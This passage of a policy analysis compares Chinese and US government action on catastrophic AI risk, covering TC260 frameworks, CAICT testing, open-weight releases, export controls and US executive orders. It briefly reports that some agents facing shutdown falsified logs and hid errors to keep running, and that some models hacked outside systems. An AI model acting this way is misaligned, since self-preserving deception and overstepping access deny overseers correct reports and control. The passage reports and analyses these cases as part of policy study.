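In version 3.0, TC260 criticises both open and closed models. Users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards. With a closed model, the company designs the safeguards alone, and outsiders have trouble checking them. The comparison is fair, but it also suits China, since the leading American models are closed. The television presenter who interviewed Wen said that version 3.0 forbids certain ways of downloading and using open models. Xi had encouraged open source in his WAIC speech two months earlier, so TC260 was unlikely to oppose releasing open models.

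### Innovation is still the "first priority"

Despite two years of increasingly worrying examples, the opening principles of version 3.0 list the aims in the same order as in 2024, with promoting AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务), ahead of preventing risk.

The wording may be partly ritual, because the Party has long called development its first priority in governing. Officials also see safety and innovation as compatible. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regulatory sandboxes give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. Wen describes a "dynamic balance", with stricter safety measures for riskier work.

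The speed of follow-up is better evidence of priorities than word order. Near the end of the same sentence, the drafters propose to study "consensus-based" guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. In autumn 2025, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quoted the framework's call for such guidelines. A year later, TC260 was still proposing to study them. Standards for labelling AI-generated content went from the first framework to legal force in about a year. Rules for labels are much easier to write than rules for superintelligence, but the difference in speed still suggests that regulators considered labelling more pressing.

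The space version 3.0 gives to each type of risk supports the same conclusion. In the Chinese text, the list of risks spends about three pages on inherent risks, six on application risks and two on secondary risks. The two pages on secondary risks cover AI that escapes human control, along with effects on society, the environment and ethics. However, a nine-page appendix covers the risks of AI agents, and some of those, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, are small-scale versions of AI escaping human control.

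### CAICT and the arms control white paper

In November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report that ranks AI safety risks, including loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT judged risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because it considered the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It gave data leaks by chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they are common, although they do much less damage.

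This method is bound to rank future catastrophes low. Loss of control over AGI is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so counting both likelihood and maturity lowers its ranking twice for the same reason.

Multiplying probability by harm would give a very different ranking. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI disaster that killed a billion people would mean an expected toll of a million deaths, far more than from any leak of customer data. CAICT was probably ranking risks by what regulators should deal with first. It also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, which an agency that dismissed the danger wouldn't do.

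The ranking is also a year old and comes from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, not from the CAC. CAICT may have revised it since the incidents that TC260 describes.

CAICT's other work is mixed. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, notes in ChinAI that a 2025 CAICT report lists failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks of more capable models. But he found that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed. In April 2024 it covered subjects such as whether models seek power, but an update a year later reported results only for hallucination, where models make things up.

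The State Council's information office issued its arms control white paper three days after the CAICT report. As a central government statement, it carried more authority than anything from CAICT or TC260. It described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (with both peaceful and military uses) as "increasingly prominent" and called for weapons systems to remain under human control. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI.

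That omission can't be due to ignorance, because TC260 had warned about nuclear and biological weapons only two months earlier. Concordia AI suggests that the government mentioned chemicals because it had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety and wanted to draw attention to its leadership. If so, the government chose the subject more for diplomatic reasons than because chemical weapons worry it most. Still, the choice suggests that AI misuse was not yet a standard part of Chinese arms control policy.

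A similar gap appeared that month at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. A committee of experts co-led by Zeng Yi published a report there, warning of threats to human survival and proposing international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. The official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not mention its safety.

### Content control and political security

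The Chinese state has given far more attention to political content than to catastrophic risk. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive material, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Version 2.0 of the framework covered nearly 30 risks, but Sheehan and Singer didn't expect its new material on weapons and loss of control to replace political content as the top priority.

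CAICT reported that foreign evaluations tend to test for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported in 2025 that China's first national standards on AI security also dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

Even "alignment" can refer to content. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that false or biased training data can interfere with "values alignment" (价值观对齐) and lead a model to produce illegal information. A Chinese engineer might think first of what a chatbot will say about the Party, whereas an American engineer might read the warning as a concern about the system's goals.

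Because *anquan* is such a broad term, TC260 can also put very different risks on one list. A few pages after discussing models that resist shutdown, it lists among the inherent risks "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, so American export controls count as an AI safety problem under this definition.

People who work in Chinese AI seem to have much the same concerns. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in the geopolitics newsletter Geopolitechs, reported in spring 2026 that they were still focused mostly on chip restrictions, registering their models with the government, content rules and copyright.

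The Party's interest in political control, which makes it intolerant of independent newspapers, could also make it take loss of control over AI more seriously. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too. In response, the Party might put more emphasis on monitoring users and companies than a Western safety researcher would.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

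The biggest change is that loss of control over AI went from an item on a technical committee's list of risks in 2024 to something Xi Jinping was raising with the Politburo and foreign governments by 2026. He repeated in Washington in September that AI must stay under human control, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

Official documents have also repeated some of Xi's language. He listed monitoring, early warning and emergency response in his Politburo remarks in April 2025, and the same list appeared in the Five-Year Plan in March 2026 and his WAIC speech in July. In September, TC260 included it almost word for word in its principle on preventing loss of control. The drafters also wrote that they were looking for answers to the four questions about AI that Xi had posed in Shanghai. This is how the Chinese system is supposed to turn a speech into policy, and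 it is evidence that officials took the speech seriously, although they could also just be repeating phrases they know they are expected to use.

China is still committed to developing AI rapidly. In the same month that Xi visited Washington, China's foreign ministry rejected American proposals to slow down frontier AI. The ministry's position could be consistent with Xi's, because Chinese officials may believe they can keep AI under control through testing, monitoring and emergency plans, without slowing it down. Many American executives say something similar about their own companies.

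China's binding rules have changed more slowly than its leaders' speeches. Lu wrote in July 2026 that China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on which models companies may release. Such rules would take developers time and money to follow, so they would be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than another speech.

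## Do China's safety initiatives show concern about catastrophe?

Some of China's safety initiatives show concern about catastrophe, but nearly all of those are voluntary. State-backed laboratories and standards bodies in China have begun testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and one laboratory has proposed limits that no model should cross. The rules companies must obey mostly deal with political content, children, hacking and the leaking of Chinese technology abroad. There is no public record of a Chinese regulator stopping a release because the model might cause a catastrophe.

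### CnAISDA

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A less obvious member is CCID, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry that has done little work on AI. CCID may be there to handle administration, as it does for various trade associations, or to advocate for development.

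CnAISDA imposes no requirements. In June 2025 it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It doesn't test models, although some of its members do. Its listed address is at Tsinghua, and its website appeared to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

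Its founders nevertheless used their launch document, which Singer and colleagues quote, to propose thresholds that would give early warning of AI capable of causing a catastrophe or threatening human survival. They also called for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

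In July 2025, an official from China's economic planning agency said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, this was the first public confirmation by an official. Singer and colleagues think that the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backs them mainly because it wants to be included in international discussions.

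### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Chinese initiative most clearly aimed at catastrophe is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Developers are supposed to look for early warning signs in each area and keep their models from crossing a set of red lines. The laboratory also published tests of 18 leading models against these limits.

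The framework is voluntary. Adopting it could be expensive for a company, because a model that crossed a red line would need more work before release or might never be released. So far the main expense has been the testing, which a state-backed laboratory carried out.

CAICT's tests are closer to government, but companies choose whether to take part. They register their models, and CAICT assesses them, issues certificates and publishes results. Ding reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that most published results are anonymous, so a bad score does little harm to a company's reputation.

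In July 2025, CAICT published results from safety tests of how 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu behave when writing computer code. It rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Concordia AI reports that most of the coding models CAICT evaluated lacked adequate safeguards against helping hackers. Ding had earlier concluded that CAICT's benchmark had been reduced to testing for little besides hallucinations, but has since said that he missed these tests.

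Some of CAICT's other findings are about content. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes in DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and CAICT called this a new type of "content security risk".

CAICT widened its benchmark in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, among other subjects, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The first results of the year covered AI agents on phones and other devices, and many of the agents did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. CAICT planned to test only some of the new subjects in the first half of 2026, and it was unclear when results on loss of control would appear.

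### The new standards group

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a security evaluation centre. The group matters because Chinese regulators often turn standards into requirements.

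At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But the six priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary: risk grading for AI applications, assessments of companies' security capabilities, AI companions, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could help prevent loss of control, depending on what the standards require.

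Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data or an agent using a tool without permission. The report also recommends limiting how independently agents can act and giving people ways to intervene.

Some people in the Chinese policy process may still be undecided about AI misuse and loss of control. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker recalled asking people in that process in September 2025 why these risks had become more prominent. They said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it.

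### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and advance research on frontier safety.

In July 2025, the alliance and CAICT released a new version of the commitments, which 22 companies had signed. It added pledges to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations and to take part in international discussions of safety. But it didn't define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent, and it dropped the earlier references to agents and robots. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, but the examples were too general to show what any one company was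 doing.

The international commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are more demanding. Companies that sign them promise to name a level of danger and say what they will do if a model reaches that level. Zhipu signed at the time, and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

Chinese companies appear to be spending money on safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on curbs on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi. Companies also have commercial reasons for such measures, since business customers don't want an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems.

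### The binding rules

Chinese companies have no choice about the following rules, apart from the draft export controls:

| Rule | What it requires | Main purpose | Could it restrain a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI registration, 2023 | Companies register before offering a service to the Chinese public | Political and other content | Yes, if the CAC tested for dangerous abilities |
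| Cybersecurity Law, revised in October 2025 | The state improves AI risk monitoring and oversight | Cybersecurity and AI development | Only through further rules |
| Ethics review, April 2026 | Committees review AI projects before they proceed | Research ethics | Possibly, and at an early stage |
| AI companions, July 2026 | Providers protect minors and don't encourage dependence | Child protection and mental health | No |
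| Export controls, draft of October 2026 | Exporters obtain licences for restricted technology, and may not export some of it | Leaks of technology, and misuse | Yes, for transfers abroad |

None of these rules has catastrophe as its main purpose, but several could help to prevent one.

Registration gives the state the most power. According to Lawfare, 748 generative AI services had registered with the CAC by the end of 2025, and another 435 products built on registered models had completed a separate filing. Companies submit a self-assessment of more than 100 pages, covering subjects such as the sources of their training data and their models' performance on content tests.

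The tests, whose question banks companies must update every month, are heavily political. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard and found that they treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. It then asked three leading Chinese chatbots for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures.

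The CAC could use the same process to keep dangerous models from Chinese consumers, for example by requiring companies to show that their models wouldn't help with biological weapons. But registration covers services for the public, so it wouldn't apply to a model that escapes while its developers are still testing it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whose interview Ding summarises, says that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier AI, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government promptly.

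Ethics review could fill part of this gap because it comes earlier. Ten government bodies issued the final measures in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that exception. The effect on frontier developers will depend on which projects count as high-risk and whether a company's own committee would refuse an important one.

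China's rules on AI companions are a serious attempt to prevent harm, but they have nothing to do with extinction. They also show how regulators weigh safety against cost. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as when a user is thinking of suicide. The final version instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, which is much cheaper for companies. Protection for children became stricter, with parental consent required for users under 14.

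China has relied mostly on warnings and guidance for AI agents, and officials evidently act quickly once a risk has appeared. In February 2026, after the agent OpenClaw became popular, the industry ministry warned of its security flaws. The national cybersecurity emergency team followed in March, and then the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports that regulators issued broader guidance in May, including plans to explore digital identities for agents.

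China has no general AI law that deals with catastrophe. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed one that would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law has also called for rules on extreme risks. But two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for a comprehensive law, partly because AI changes so fast.

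### Export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some large models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public could comment on the rest until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals.

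The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft export controls was to stop people from misusing AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. This could prevent a serious cyberattack. Other parts of the draft are plainly about secrets and competition. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of large-model technology trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It gives the outflow of core technology as a main reason for the revision, and includes no quotes expressing concern about AI escaping control.

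DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft controls focus on the top-ranked models. That focus would matter for catastrophic risk, since the most capable models are usually the most dangerous. But they are also the most valuable, so the focus doesn't show what the ministry was worried about. Before the draft came out, Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was unclear whether talk of restrictions came from concern about alignment or fear of losing know-how.

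Foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, apps and online interfaces. This helps Chinese companies sell their services, but it also makes some sense for safety, because a company that runs the model itself can watch for abuse and cut off users.

### Why open models are the hard case

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training. With suitable hardware and software, the weights are enough to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

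Suppose a developer publishes a model like this and learns a month later that it can help a novice make a virus more contagious. The developer can delete the download page, but people will already have copies and can pass them on. They can run the model without an internet connection, so nobody can monitor what they ask it. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A model of Kimi K3's size needs a lot of expensive hardware to run, which would stop most amateurs but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

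The developer of a closed model could fix the problem that afternoon. Thieves could still steal the model's weights, but they wouldn't need to if the developer published them.

TC260 acknowledges this problem in its latest framework. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University, think that open models don't urgently need regulation yet but that a sudden jump in abilities could change this. They want a permanent centre to assess open models, with controls that depend on how capable a model is and how widely it could spread. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* finds that the government may adopt tiered controls like these.

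In February 2025, Fu Ying defended open models on safety grounds. She conceded that they might be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. This is a good argument about flaws such as hidden bugs, but a much weaker one about a model that can help make weapons, because finding the problem doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Chinese officials have so far let companies release very capable models. Graham Webster concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials didn't regard releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

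Companies release open models mostly for commercial reasons. Free models bring publicity, investors and talent, and a company short of chips can't serve every user itself. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Moonshot technicians say their research team preferred openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. If Moonshot closes a future model, safety may not be the reason.

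The draft export controls could let the government block the release of a model's weights, but they don't seem designed to end open releases. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said six days after the draft was published that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

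Zhipu's GLM-5.3 may offer a middle way. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the model had a staged release. In a staged release, developers generally widen access step by step, for instance by giving the model to trusted testers first, then offering it online, and publishing the weights last. This gives them time to find dangerous abilities while they can still withdraw the model.

A developer that stages a release shows that it is willing to wait, which puts it at a disadvantage when rivals release new models every few weeks. But staging prevents a catastrophe only if the developer would cancel the last step after a bad result. A company might also stage a release because it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone at once, or to earn some money before giving the model away.

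### Concordia AI's measurements

In July, Concordia AI published *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, the latest edition of its review of Chinese policy and research. Its database of technical papers and its platform for monitoring risks from frontier models also give some idea of how AI safety in China is changing.

Chinese researchers are publishing many more AI safety papers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Concordia AI's database recorded a couple a month in 2023 and 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. The podcast's host estimates that researchers in the US and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

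Some of this work is directly about loss of control. Researchers at a Beijing university and China Mobile tested ten leading models as agents on tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents facing possible shutdown sometimes falsified logs and hid their errors to keep running.

The models themselves are not getting safer in every respect. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety from loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. It had launched a new version of its platform a few weeks earlier, so a change of method might explain part of the rise.

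Concordia AI promotes AI safety work in China and belongs to the TC260 working group whose progress it reports, so it isn't neutral. It also decides which papers count as safety research. However, it is often frank about weak results, such as the companies' vague commitments.

### Growing concern, international standing or Party control?

MIRI and Concordia AI both see growing concern in China. MIRI's evidence consists almost entirely of statements, such as a Chinese ambassador's remark to the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI also counts CnAISDA as evidence, but wrongly dates its founding to June 2025.

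Concordia AI's evidence is better because it includes what institutions have done. Scientists who worry about catastrophe now hold positions where they can influence policy. Zhou chairs the group that writes AI safety standards. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". CAICT has added loss of control to its tests. This is what one would expect if the government were starting to take the problem seriously.

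But growing concern doesn't explain why CnAISDA had no staff of its own four months after its launch, or why companies could publish models like Kimi K3 for anyone to download. If leaders were very worried about misuse, they would probably have restricted open weights first, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

Alternatively, China may talk about catastrophe to gain influence abroad. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group raised this possibility about Xi's speech, but said official thinking might really have changed as Chinese models caught up. The evidence for this reading is strong in the case of CnAISDA, which has an English website and no domestic duties. The reading also fits the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* responds sceptically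 to Xi's speech there, saying that China "has never been short on its rhetoric".

A desire for international standing can't easily explain safety work that few foreigners notice, such as ethics committees at Chinese companies and CAICT's anonymous test results. The export controls could even harm China's image, since the country has been trying to attract foreign users with free models.

China Media Project argues that "safety" in China mainly means Party control. It notes that 10 of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 commitments also contributed to the CAC's standards, and infers that they probably understood the commitments in the same political sense. The binding rules give this argument a lot of support, because the state uses its strongest power over AI companies to police content. Political requirements are increasingly built into technical standards for generative AI, according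 to a July 2026 report cited by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026).

But a company can help write content rules because it has to follow them and still worry about losing control of its models. A desire for Party control also doesn't explain why a state-backed laboratory would set red lines for self-replication, or why CAICT would want to know whether models deceive their testers. A government that cared only about political control would also have reason to object to open weights, since anyone who can retrain a model to help with hacking can also retrain it to discuss Taiwan. The Party may not mind much, however, because a company that offers the altered model to the Chinese public still has to register it.

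The three explanations probably apply to different people. Scientists such as Yao and Zeng seem worried about catastrophe, diplomats want China to help write the rules, and the CAC's job is to control content. Sinica Podcast similarly described officials trying to balance competitiveness, cybersecurity and controllability in the state's approach to advanced models.

It would be easier to tell which concern comes first if the working group under Zhou wrote a standard on weapons knowledge or loss of control, and the CAC then refused to register a popular model that failed it. Such a refusal would be hard to explain without real concern about catastrophe, because it would hurt a Chinese company and do little for political control.

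## What has the US government said and done about catastrophic risk?

The US government's position has changed at least twice since 2023, so how it compares with China's depends on the date. Joe Biden made AI companies report whether their models might copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon. Donald Trump scrapped that requirement in January 2025, and for more than a year his officials talked mainly about winning the AI race. In mid-2026 they held back three powerful models, mostly because they feared hacking and foreign spies. They have only recently begun to mention the risk of losing control of AI.

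### Biden's reporting duty

Biden began with voluntary pledges from leading AI companies, which promised in July 2023 to manage AI's risks. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, contains the text of the pledges and also announced that an executive order was coming.

Biden signed the order on 30 October. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) singles out general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its three examples of the danger are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". China's TC260 first described runaway AI in its own publication about ten months later.

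Companies building such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, including any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons or replicate itself. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to train a model at the threshold.

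This duty was binding, but companies only had to report their results, not pass a test. Under the order, a company could tell the Commerce Department that its model was good at designing viruses and still release it the next day.

Catastrophe was one of several stated reasons. Biden's opening paragraph also mentioned fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and national security.

### "Global AI dominance"

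Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy. The only fault he mentioned in AI systems was "ideological bias".

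Vice-President JD Vance took the same position at the Paris AI summit that February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he told other leaders, according to the transcript in *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He gave growth and competition as his reasons. But he added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges (2025) quotes that remark with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

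In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a way to free innovators from regulation. CAISI continued the institute's testing and was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. That wording largely excluded loss of control, which was then still mostly hypothetical.

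Some concern about catastrophic risk survived in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan and quotes its judgement that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance". But the full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The plan gives CAISI the job of testing frontier models for these dangers. It also proposes that institutions doing federally funded research buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which would make a biological attack harder with or without AI. The plan's stated reason for these measures is national security.

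The plan also says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends research on how to interpret and control them. The White House's stated concern was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, not that they might escape human control.

The plan uses "alignment" in a political sense too. It recommends that CAISI study how closely Chinese models are aligned with the Communist Party's talking points. American officials, like Chinese ones, are sometimes referring to political content when they discuss what is wrong with a model, though they have much less power to make companies change it.

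The official line was the same as late as February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, recalled that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

Judging by official statements that month, China seemed more worried than the US. In late 2023, the US had seemed more worried. It had just required companies to report tests for self-replication, while China's main statement was a diplomatic document about keeping AI safe and controllable in general.

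### Hacking changes the policy

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, traces Trump's 2 June executive order to that announcement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach.

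The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on a classified test of the models' hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

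Trump's stated reasons were national security, cyber defence and dominance. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. As written, it wouldn't cover a model that was very good at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model, but the new early-access arrangement wouldn't apply.

Lawfare reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days for its inspection instead of 30, and that the White House cancelled the draft's signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, after phone calls from the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The most prominent public objection was that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

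Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it private. Fortune (2026) described reports that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for the company's employees. If the reports are right, the framework covers models still inside the company, which China's registration system misses, but outsiders can't check the reports. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported that it was still unpublished and that no outsiders knew which models it covered.

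### Two models withdrawn

Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos or another new model, Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), "export" included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called this unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how Anthropic disabled access to both models in response.

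Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter. This national security concern overlaps with catastrophic misuse, because a hostile army could do enormous damage with an excellent hacking tool. It has little to do with loss of control, because the letter restricted users by nationality, and a model that might escape its developers is just as dangerous when an American is using it.

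The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, DW reported, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

This intervention was costly for an American company. There is no publicly known case of a Chinese regulator pulling a leading domestic model because of what it could do. But the intervention is not good evidence that Washington had thought hard about catastrophic risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration had also been fighting Anthropic in court since early in the year over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate but thinks this history leaves little reason to trust the motive.

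OpenAI also delayed the broad launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The company released it to a small group of partners on 26 June, and Sam Altman called the delay "bad news". Officials approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the one in Lawfare, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* makes a similar point about company-by-company decisions without published rules. They seem right about the effect, at least that summer, since two of the leading American developers waited for official permission to sell their best models. Making companies wait for approval does sacrifice speed. But because the system is secret, it is hard to tell which dangers, beyond hacking and foreign access, would lead officials to hold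 a model back.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks, including external evaluation and independent board-level oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, which more accurately describes how enforceable it is.

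The accord was a response to safety failures, including OpenAI models that had hacked outside systems. It was also a statement of confidence in the industry, which Trump praised for its "tremendous self-policing". It mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks seemed to think it had settled the matter.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced some dates, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

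- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board "will aim" to meet by then to review compliance.

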